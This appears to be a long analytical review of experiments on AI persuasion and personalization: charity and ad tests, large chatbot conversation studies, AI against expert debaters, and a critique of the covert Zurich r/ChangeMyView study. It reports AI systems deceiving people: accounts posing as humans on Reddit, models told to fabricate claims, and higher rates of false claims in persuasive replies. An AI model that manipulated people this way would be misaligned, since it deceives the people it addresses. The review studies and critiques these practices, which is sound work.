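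To compare what GPT-4 had written, the researchers also had a newer model, GPT-4o, summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence, then used software to map the summaries by meaning. The summaries of generic and personalized messages largely overlapped. The researchers welcome this as a sign that their groups differed in presentation and not in the quality of the arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 was making much the same case to everyone, while microtargeting is meant to find the argument that suits a particular person. A one-sentence summary would miss smaller differences, such as the choice of examples.

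### Newer tests with charity appeals and advertisements

For their charity experiments, Caffier and colleagues divided readers into 24 demographic groups and had GPT-4.5 and human writers write posts of up to 280 characters for each group. In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized appeals had no clear advantage over generic ones, but they received a share of people's donations that was 3.8 percentage points larger (0.3 to 7.3) than mismatched appeals did.

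In the second experiment, with 642 people, personalized appeals did beat generic ones, by a standardized difference of 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21). Mismatched appeals raised 11.0% of the bonus for charity, almost the same as the 11.1% for generic ones.

Only the human-written posts were new in the second experiment. Laypeople wrote them for their own demographic group, and Caffier and colleagues think this closer fit between writers and readers explains the gain. If so, the result mostly reflects people rather than AI. The donation data don't show whether this explanation is right, because the difference between human and AI personalization was not statistically significant.

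The personalization experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads*, which first appeared in 2024, has a weaker design. GPT-3.5 wrote two one-line advertisements for an invented phone, one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism. Each of 400 people rated one advertisement, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human. Among those who saw GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for others (P = 0.02). Among those who saw its neuroticism advertisement, people high in neuroticism gave lower ratings than others (3.77 compared with 4.15), but the difference was not significant.

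These comparisons are between different people who read the same text. Open people may just be keener on new phones, in which case they would have rated any phone advertisement highly. To rule that out, the researchers would need to show that open people preferred this advertisement to another one by more than other people did. The paper's second experiment, with 800 people, used no personal data, so it didn't test personalization. Participants preferred AI-made advertisements to human-made ones 59.1% of the time.

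### What the baseline does to the result

In the second charity experiment, people also rated how persuasive each post was. How well the AI-written posts did depends heavily on the baseline their ratings are compared with.

| AI-written post | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Generic | 4.94 |
| Personalized | 4.93 |
| Mismatched | 4.55 |

Caffier and colleagues found that personalized posts scored no higher than generic ones. Personalized posts did score 0.38 points higher than mismatched ones (P < 0.001), but only because writing for the wrong person lowered a post's score. Without the generic posts for comparison, they could have reported that personalization works.

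The mismatched posts were written for someone about as different from the reader as possible. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Few real campaigns would make that mistake, so the comparison probably overstates how much a realistic error would reduce persuasion.

Most of the reported gains from AI-written messages come from comparing well-matched messages with badly matched ones, and the gains over generic messages appear much weaker.

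| Experiment | What the model knew | Outcome | Personalized minus generic | 95% interval or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | One personality trait | Rating, 1–7 | +0.43 | About +0.1 to +0.7 |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | One personality trait | Rating, 1–7 | +0.17 | About −0.2 to +0.5 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political attributes | Agreement, 0–100 | −1.37 | About −3.6 to +0.8 |
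| Argyle and colleagues | Eleven demographic and political attributes | Policy views | No clear difference | Could detect about 1.5 to 2 points |
| Caffier and colleagues, AI posts in second experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Rating, 1–7 | −0.01 | Not significant |

The choice of baseline therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The Rome advertisement beat a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts would not have reported a significant gain even against mismatched messages, the easier comparison, because their personalized messages beat those by only 1.71 points across all issues (P = 0.15).

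Comparing matched with mismatched messages is still useful for some decisions. A campaign with two finished advertisements and no generic one needs to know whether it matters who sees which. The comparison also shows the harm bad data can do. If software often guesses people's attributes wrong, a campaign could lose more from mismatched messages than it gains from matched ones. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when they doubt their data.

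### Personality or demographics

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the Rome experiment, answered Hackenburg and Margetts in a published letter. They argued that the null result was to be expected because the experiment had used "simple sociodemographics" and not "rich psychological characteristics". In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called this puzzling because decades of research show that party, race, age and gender shape people's political views, and campaigns can obtain these facts but rarely know anyone's personality. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their experiment did not show that AI personalization can never work.

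There is little evidence for the letter's explanation. Matz and colleagues gave the model little psychological information, just one trait described in a few words. Their data also suggest that a simple political attribute can be just as useful. Liberals preferred climate speeches about care and fairness, and political ideology predicted this preference (coefficient 0.22, 0.08 to 0.37) about as well as personality predicted people's choice of sneaker advertisement. Hackenburg and Margetts included ideology among the attributes they gave GPT-4. Demographics clearly mattered to readers of the charity posts, who disliked AI-written appeals aimed at someone else.

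None of these experiments directly compared messages matched to personality with messages matched to demographics. To do so, researchers would have to test both kinds on the same topic with similar readers, alongside a generic message. Most of the personality studies are about products, and most lack a generic message, so a difference between their results and those of the demographic studies could have several causes.

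Matching people's opinions may matter more than matching their personality or demographics. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They varied whether the chatbot behaved like an extravert or an introvert and which side it took. People found it more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality made little or no difference, though introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and competent.

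This was a different kind of matching, because the researchers changed the chatbot's own character instead of asking it to choose arguments that suited the user. People are also, unsurprisingly, impressed by arguments for what they already believe, but a persuader usually wants to change an opinion and can't do that by agreeing with it. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that personality is the most valuable thing for a persuader to know about someone.

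### Products, charities and politics

The remaining explanation is that some topics leave more room for personalization than others. Matz and colleagues suggest this as one reason personalization worked for a trip to Rome and not for sneakers. The trip offers nightlife to one person and museums to another, while sneakers offer much the same thing to everyone. The researchers also note that when a purchase is expensive, people may pay more attention to how well it suits them.

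The other studies seem to agree, since the clearest gain over a generic message was for a product and the two political studies found none, but this difference could also come from what they measured. The product studies asked people to rate advertisements or say what they would spend, while the political studies measured whether people's views had changed. In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts count the direct measurement of attitude change as a strength of their design. In the iPhone experiment, a match improved people's opinion of the advertisement but not what they would pay, so the political studies might also have found a gain if they had asked how persuasive the messages seemed.

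In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) tested the role of the topic more directly in three experiments with 618 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform. GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages for people high or low in a trait, and participants said which message in each pair was more persuasive. In the first experiment, about smartwatches and flu vaccination, people preferred the version that matched their personality in only one of four combinations of topic and trait.

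When the researchers looked at the texts, they found that GPT-4 had called the smartwatch "a timepiece of art" for open, artistic people and said little about its functions, which are the main reasons to buy one. For traditional people, it had listed health data, calls and payments. When the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same functions in both versions, matching effects appeared in nearly every comparison, at about 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations. In the political experiments, GPT-4 may similarly have dropped its best argument about China to suit a particular reader, which would explain why the generic messages did so much better.

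Their third experiment covered five other topics, including a music festival and disaster relief. Matching effects appeared again, but most topics also had a version that people preferred regardless of their own personality. For the festival, people preferred the extravert's version by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. The largest matching effect for any topic was a gap of 0.68 between people high and low in a trait, which would put each group about 0.34 from the average. Even if the festival had an effect that large, introverts would still have preferred the extravert's version by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so an organizer would have done better sending that version to everyone than matching advertisements to personality.

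## Large conversation experiments in which personal data added little

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can ask questions, answer objections and change its argument partway through. Personal data could therefore be more useful to a chatbot, because it has several chances to use the data, or less useful, because it can learn about the person during the conversation. The largest test so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a set of three experiments in which personal data made chatbots less than half a point more persuasive on a 100-point scale.

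The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but many people took part in more than one experiment, so the number of different people was 42,357. Each participant received a political proposal from a list of 707, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public spaces. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. They then chatted with one of 19 models for two to ten turns and rated the proposal again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted with a model about subjects such as dogs or iPhones.

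All participants answered the same questions beforehand, but the software used the answers for only about half of them, chosen at random. The rest were a proper comparison group, with the same models, topics and format but no personalization. The experiments were far larger than Salvi and colleagues' study, with more than 91,000 conversations.

### Three ways to personalize a conversation

The simplest method changed only the prompt. In the first experiment, the software added the participant's rating and written explanation to the prompt, with an instruction to tailor the replies. In the other two, it could add nine more facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how much the issue mattered to the person. Hackenburg and Margetts had used much the same method for written messages, but they didn't give their model the reader's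 existing opinion on the issue.

The second method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The researchers trained two of Meta's openly available Llama models, one small and one very large, on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations selected from the first experiment. About half of these examples included the participant's personal data, so the models could learn how a successful persuader had responded to a particular kind of person.

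The third method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuaded the person would be. Each time a new participant wrote something, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. In the personalized version, the reward model also received the participant's data, so it could choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. The researchers classify this method as post-training, along with fine-tuning, although it doesn't change the chatbot itself.

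### Less than half a point

Across all methods, personal data added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The effect is almost certainly real, but very small. The supplementary results give 11 estimates for different models and methods, none above 1 point. The figures below average these estimates by method, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

| Method | Gain from personal data, in points | 95% interval |
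|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | +0.39 | 0.14 to 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned model | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Reward model, with or without fine-tuning | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.10 |

The reward model may have used the data slightly better than a prompt did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A rough calculation from the interval suggests that an experiment would need about 44,000 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. The political experiments with written messages found no benefit, but they were far smaller and could have missed a gain of this size.

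Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how other changes affected persuasion. Their most basic prompt, an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.34 points. The last column of the table shows each gain as a share of that effect.

| Change | Gain, in points | 95% interval | Share of 8.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding personal data | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 | 5% |
| Reward model on commercial models | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 | 8% |
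| Ten times more computation in training | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | 19% |
| Instruction to supply information | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 | 27% |
| Reward model on open models | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 | 28% |

The reward model helped the small Llama model most, raising the Llama model's persuasive effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points. This increase is the source of the paper's claim that post-training can boost persuasion by up to 51%. It made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

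The figure for computation is somewhat uncertain. Larger models were clearly more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, whose developers used their own post-training methods, the gain from ten times more computation was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.50 points, although the two are probably the same size.

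These comparisons also leave out the resources each method requires. Based on the paper's overall trend, a developer would need nearly twice as much training computation to match the 0.43-point gain from personal data. A campaign that already has a voter database can get the same gain by adding that data to its prompt. Personalizing could therefore still be rational, although a campaign that had to choose one method would do much better by telling its chatbot to supply more information.

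### Facts did more than tailoring

The instruction to supply information was one of eight that the researchers assigned at random. Others were to tell stories, to point out that other people agreed, or to argue like a politician in Parliament. Two were a kind of personalization. In "moral reframing," the model was instructed to connect the proposal to the person's own values, and in "deep canvassing," to draw out the person's views before making an argument. These did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, by 0.78 and 1.53 points respectively. The researchers caution that both techniques may still work when humans use them, since people may not believe that an AI is really listening.

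To find out why the information prompt did so well, the researchers measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims the model made in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per claim. At that rate, all the personal data added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

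The experiments randomized the prompts and not the number of facts, so they don't show that each additional fact changes people's minds. A model that cites many figures may also sound more confident or write longer replies. The reward model's results suggest that something besides the number of claims also mattered. It increased the open models' claims by an average of 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would predict a gain of about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion.

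Responses with more claims also contained more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with the fact-checkers'. It judged 81% of all claims to be mostly accurate. The information prompt lowered this share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it lowered the share from 82% to 72% in one experiment and from 70% to 56% in another. The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

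To test whether falsehoods made the models more persuasive or were a side effect of producing so many claims, the researchers explicitly told the large Llama model to make things up. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (−0.73 points, P = 0.16). This only weakly supports the side-effect explanation, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points, and a much larger increase might have had a different effect.

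The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal data. They used software to predict which conditions would be most persuasive, then looked at 500 conversations from those conditions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and moved people who had initially disagreed with the proposal by 26.1 points. The models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

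### Why personal data helped so little

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people differ less in which arguments persuade them than advocates of microtargeting assume. That would explain the small gain from personal data, but the gain would also be small if people differ a great deal and the models were bad at working out how. The result can't show which explanation is right.

Another possible explanation is that the generic model gets much of the same information during the conversation. It starts with only the topic, but people then type their opinions, reasons and objections, which all become part of its input. In the first experiment, the personalized models had only the person's rating and a short explanation of it, which many people would have repeated in their first message or two. The 0.43 points would then measure the effect of having that information from the start rather than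 a minute later, and the effect of having it at all may be considerably larger.

The researchers did not test this interpretation, but the first experiment offers slight support for it. People who talked to a generic model wrote slightly more messages than those who talked to a personalized one. With the basic prompt, for example, they averaged 7.2 messages rather than 6.9 in the first conversation. The generic models may have needed the extra messages to identify people's views, but people may also have written more for some unrelated reason.

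If models without personal data catch up by learning about the person from their replies, personal data should help more in a single written message, where there are no replies. The political experiments with written messages found no clear gain either, which is evidence against this explanation. But those experiments mostly used demographics, while people in a conversation mainly reveal their opinions and reasons. A better test would have two models write one message each and give only one of them the reader's own explanation of their view.

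The Levers experiments contain some of the data for this test, because around 2,400 participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation, and about half of those messages were personalized. The researchers analyzed personalization only in the conversations, and a comparison of the messages would probably miss a gain of less than about two points. They did find that conversation was much more persuasive than a message from the same model, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Some of that difference could come from the model learning about the person, but a conversation also gives the model more time and space to make arguments.

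A long reply full of facts may also have the same effect as targeting, without using personal data. In their later paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a model that makes more claims may be more likely to hit on the argument a particular person finds convincing. They say their data can't distinguish this from simpler explanations, such as each claim persuading people a little more or people taking a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

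### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

These results do not limit how persuasive AI can be compared with people. When the Levers experiments finished in May 2025, the published evidence still suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, published in December 2025, found no overall difference, but it included only studies available by 22 May. Of its 12 comparisons, seven involved a single written message and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

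The researchers tried to explain those differences by analyzing the model, topic and format together. In that analysis, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated five effects from 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) was a much stronger test. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all instructed to supply information. The experiments did not use personalization, so any advantage AI had over humans did not depend on a profile of the person being persuaded.

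| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on opinions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid participants | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
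| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

To strengthen the human side, the researchers ran the tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth. The 56 debaters included four world champions, chose the policy positions themselves, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let 43 of them practice against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

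AI also won over 48% of the people who began on the other side, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It waited an average of 92 seconds before each message and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Because the researchers restricted speed and length together, it is unclear which matters more. People also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

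The tie suggests that the AI wins by producing more material in the same time, not through special insight into people. This offers human persuaders limited reassurance, because nobody who campaigns with a chatbot has a reason to slow it down. The experiment may also have exaggerated the gap somewhat. Human persuaders could not paste in text or start typing before the other person had replied, whereas a real campaigner could keep a file of prepared answers. The human persuaders were also limited to text, and professional canvassers are probably more used to talking.

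The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

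Most of these effects faded. The Levers researchers contacted some participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In September 2026, the team that ran the expert experiments surveyed participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

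## The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView: how it worked and what it measured

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the users of r/ChangeMyView did not know that anyone was studying them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich, who have stayed anonymous, posted AI-written comments there, and the users thought they were arguing with one another. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the extended abstract describing the results, reported that AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. But that figure compares preselected, hand-checked AI comments with nearly everything that ordinary users wrote. The abstract also reported that the AI did best when it had information about the personal attributes of the person it was answering, a result that rests on about two extra successes.

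### The forum and its deltas

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager, started r/ChangeMyView in 2013 after noticing that his friends all had similar opinions. By the time of the experiment, the forum had about 3.8 million members. A thread begins when someone, called the original poster or OP, posts a view that they hold but are willing to reconsider. The original poster awards a delta, named after the Greek letter that stands for change, to any reply that leads them to reconsider or modify the view. The forum shows each user's delta count next to their name, and users regard a high count as an honor.

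Every direct reply to a post must challenge or question at least one aspect of the poster's view. Replies to other comments may agree with the poster. The researchers could therefore treat every direct reply as an attempt to persuade. They measured success by the persuasive rate, the share of comments that received a delta.

Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026) note in *Change My View?* that a delta can mark a complete reversal, a modified view or just a conceded point. The Zurich researchers' example comes from a thread about whether teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One reply argued that unequal pay would cause resentment among teachers and steer students towards certain careers. The original poster gave it a delta for raising factors they had ignored, but didn't say whether they still supported the policy. The researchers had only deltas, with no ratings of people's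 views before and after, so they could not measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

### How the system wrote its replies

The researchers used several language models in sequence. First, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, checked whether knowledge from before 2024 was enough to answer a new post. The models' training data ended at different times, the earliest in December 2023, so the system skipped posts about later events.

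The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. It stratified the assignment by the post's topic and how easy it was to read, so that no condition would end up with, say, most of the posts about religion.

- In the Generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post.
- In the Personalization condition, they also received the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another language model had inferred these five attributes from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
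- In the Community Aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier comments that won deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

A combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the first two conditions. In all three conditions, the system drafted 16 replies to each post. A language model then compared the drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament. The system posted the winning reply after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, from a distribution centered on 15 minutes.

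A researcher also reviewed every comment. The reviewer was to delete any comment that was ethically problematic or mentioned that an AI had written it, and the team would leave that post out of the analysis. The political scientist Kevin Munger quotes this plan in his critical essay *do not worry about ethical implications*.

The team started with 34 accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within the first two weeks, so they could still post, but nobody else could see their comments. The other 13 kept posting, making about 10 to 15 comments a day in total.

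The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. But Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator of the forum, told the podcast Community Signal that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot during the experiment. He suspected a foreign government's misinformation campaign and did not report the account. Most users probably took the accounts for people, unlike most of GPT-4's opponents in Salvi and colleagues' debates.

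### The persuasive rates

The system commented on 1,061 posts over the four months. The researchers discarded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | Persuasive rate | 95% interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
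| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

The human baseline is the share of forum users' direct replies that received a delta. For the percentiles, the researchers calculated a persuasive rate for each user who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts were the users in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. A percentile of 98.2 means the AI's average rate was higher than the rates of 98.2% of the experts.

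### What the personal attributes added

The personalized replies, in the first row of the table, had the highest rate, but it was only 1.2 percentage points above the rate for the generic ones. Press coverage treated this as a victory for personalization. The Decoder, a news site about AI, headed its account of the results "Personalized AI showed the highest persuasive power". The comparison between these two conditions is the experiment's fairest test, because both used the same combination of models and posts were assigned to them at random. It is also the only comparison that shows whether the personal attributes helped.

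The researchers didn't report how many of the 478 posts were in each condition. If the split was about equal, each had around 159, so the personalized replies earned about 29 deltas and the generic ones about 27. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment, is

√(0.180 × 0.820 / 159 + 0.168 × 0.832 / 159) ≈ 0.043,

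or 4.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −7 to +9.5 points. The personal attributes might have made the replies considerably less persuasive or considerably more so.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.2 points, the researchers would have needed

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.180 × 0.820 + 0.168 × 0.832) / 0.012² ≈ 15,600

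posts in each of the two conditions. The experiment produced 478 usable posts in four months, so at that pace it would have taken about 22 years, even without the Community Aligned condition. With 159 posts per condition, the researchers could reliably detect only a gain of about 13 points, such as a rise from 17% to 30%.

The experiment therefore shows no measurable gain from personal attributes, but it doesn't rule one out. The estimated odds ratio is 1.09, with an interval of about 0.6 to 1.9. Both no benefit and 1.49, Salvi and colleagues' corrected estimate for the benefit of demographic data in debates, are well within that range. Citing the Zurich results as field evidence that personalization works means relying on two deltas.

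Even if personal data can be valuable, personalization would probably add little in this design. The models in every condition, including the generic one, already had the original poster's explanation of their view, because that is what people post on r/ChangeMyView. Hackenburg and colleagues treated such an explanation as part of the personalization in their experiments. In the Zurich experiment, personalization added the five attributes to what may already have been the most useful information.

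The attributes were also guesses, and the researchers didn't report how often the guesses were right. A wrong guess would have produced a mismatched reply, and Caffier and colleagues' readers rated mismatched appeals below generic ones. Losses from wrong guesses may have partly cancelled out the gain from correct ones, but no one can check this without the profiles.

The Community Aligned replies, which came from a model fine-tuned on the forum's winning comments, did 7.8 points worse than the generic ones, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 15 points, again assuming equal groups. It isn't clear that the fine-tuning caused this, because these replies came only from GPT-4o and the others came from three models. The forum's moderators complained in their public notice, which the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, that using multiple models for different parts of the research raised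 doubts about the findings. Their objection is sound for the Community Aligned condition but has less force against the comparison between Personalization and Generic, which used the same models.

### Whether the AI was more persuasive than people

The gap between the AI and the human baseline is far too large to be due to chance. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that AI responses were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. But the researchers randomized only the AI conditions. Human commenters chose which threads to join and how much effort to make, so the gap also reflects every other difference between the AI and human comments.

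Munger's most serious methodological criticism is that the researchers excluded the 583 of 1,061 posts (55%) that disappeared after the AI had replied. The resulting error is called post-treatment bias. If original posters tend to delete threads that annoy them and keep the ones in which they learned something, deltas will be overrepresented in the remaining threads. Munger thinks this could explain the entire effect.

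That is probably too strong. The published rates imply about 70 deltas in the 478 surviving posts. Suppose that the AI's comments on the other 583 posts would all have failed. The rate would then be

70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%,

still more than twice the human baseline. And if the researchers also left deleted posts out of the baseline, which they don't make clear, human commenters benefited from the same selection. Deletions could have greatly exaggerated the AI's advantage, but they would have trouble producing all of it. They are a smaller problem for the comparison between Personalization and Generic, unless one kind of reply made people more likely to delete their posts than the other.

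The AI also had advantages that most commenters didn't. A judging model chose each of its comments as the best of 16 drafts, whereas few people write a second draft of a Reddit comment. The researchers also planned to delete problematic AI comments and discard those posts, which would have removed some of the AI's failures, and nobody did this for the human commenters. The experiment therefore measured the performance of a whole system of drafting, judging and reviewing. This is reasonable to measure, since a real propagandist could build the same system, but it provides less evidence about how persuasive a single reply from GPT-4o would be.

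The AI comments and the human baseline also differ in length. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports a median of 226 words per comment in an archive of the AI comments. The human baseline includes every direct reply, even those of a single sentence. Munger objects that the researchers controlled for neither effort nor truth, since very few users will write as much as a language model does, and the AI could invent a personal story to suit any argument. He therefore considers the percentile ranks "completely meaningless." The ranks do compare the AI with people who posted regularly, including experts who had shown that they could change minds. But a regular user may still write a careful argument in one thread and a quick remark in the next five.

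A low human rate is also partly a result of how the forum works. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses an older collection of the forum's threads, with 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments, or about 61 per post. Many of those comments reply to other comments, but a popular post still attracts many direct replies. If 20 people reply directly and the original poster gives one delta, the persuasive rate in that thread is 5%, however good the other 19 arguments were. Several of the 19 may have made the same point as the reply that earned the delta, but an hour later. The AI usually replied early, which would have given it the first chance to make the obvious objection.

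The researchers anticipated this last problem and report that their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and its comments. The results were also consistent across topics and readability levels, and the percentiles did not depend on the exact thresholds for who counted as a user or an expert. The overall human persuasive rate in the year before the experiment did not differ significantly from the rate during it (P = 0.10). The abstract contains no other figures for these checks. The checks are good evidence against the suspicion that the AI won by being quick, but they don't address effort, length or the choice among 16 drafts.

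The topics may also have helped the AI. The experiment began in the month of the 2024 US presidential election, when, MacGregor recalls, many people were posting views about candidates. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, which must have included many of these. If the human baseline included the skipped posts, and if people are especially hard to persuade about candidates during an election, the human commenters had a harder task. Consistent results across topics are some evidence against this, though a single topic could easily include both an old argument about gun control and a dispute over last week's debate.

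The baseline favored people in one way. The researchers credited a human's direct reply with a delta if the original poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion below it. In their example thread about teachers' pay, the original poster rejected a commenter's first argument and gave a delta only when the follow-up suggested raising pay for all teachers. The AI accounts rarely had such a second chance because they almost always commented only once in a thread. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads.

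The "six times as persuasive" figure also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt to persuade. *Can AI Change Your View?* has a baseline of 2.7%, but *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes another dataset from the forum in which typically 10% to 15% of counterarguments earn a delta. Against that baseline, the generic and personalized replies would look slightly better than human ones and the Community Aligned replies slightly worse. That dataset may well contain an unusually high proportion of successful comments, so it isn't necessarily a better baseline.

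### Polite deltas and possible bots

Original posters have publicly promised to be open-minded, and they may award a delta partly to thank a commenter for a long, courteous reply. Language models are good at writing such replies. If politeness earned some of the AI's deltas, the persuasive rate would overstate how many minds it changed and exaggerate its lead over blunter human commenters. The researchers could have tested this by asking original posters about their views again a few weeks later, but that would have been hard to do while keeping the experiment covert.

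Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, list other things that the researchers did not control for, including bots and trolls. They argue that so much of Reddit's content now comes from AI that the models may have been persuading other models. Jaidka and Ahmed report that members of the forum asked the same question. Nobody knows how many original posters were bots. Random assignment should have spread them about evenly across the AI conditions, so they are unlikely to have created or hidden a large difference between personalized and generic replies. They could have distorted the comparison with people only if bots award deltas more readily to AI-written comments than to human ones. Some of the "human" comments in the baseline were presumably AI-written too, which would have made the two groups more alike.

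Given these problems, the experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the headlines. A system built from 2024 models could join a busy forum undercover and earn deltas at a higher rate than the average direct reply. The experiment was badly suited to testing whether the models argued better than a person who was trying equally hard.

Other researchers have studied that question with people's consent. OpenAI used posts from the same forum but recruited testers to evaluate the arguments, according to Alpert and Adams. That design removes the effects of replying early or competing with dozens of other replies, but it measures what testers think of an argument, not whether it changed the mind of someone who held the view. AI also beat expert persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which had 6,923 participants according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*. That makes the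 general direction of the Zurich result easier to believe, but it doesn't confirm the factor of three to six.

### The 99th percentile and existential risk

In its most alarming sentence, *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the personalized AI's percentile rank as "critically approaching thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". It cites a paper that proposes levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. On that scale, a system reaches the "Virtuoso" level when it outperforms 99% of skilled adults.

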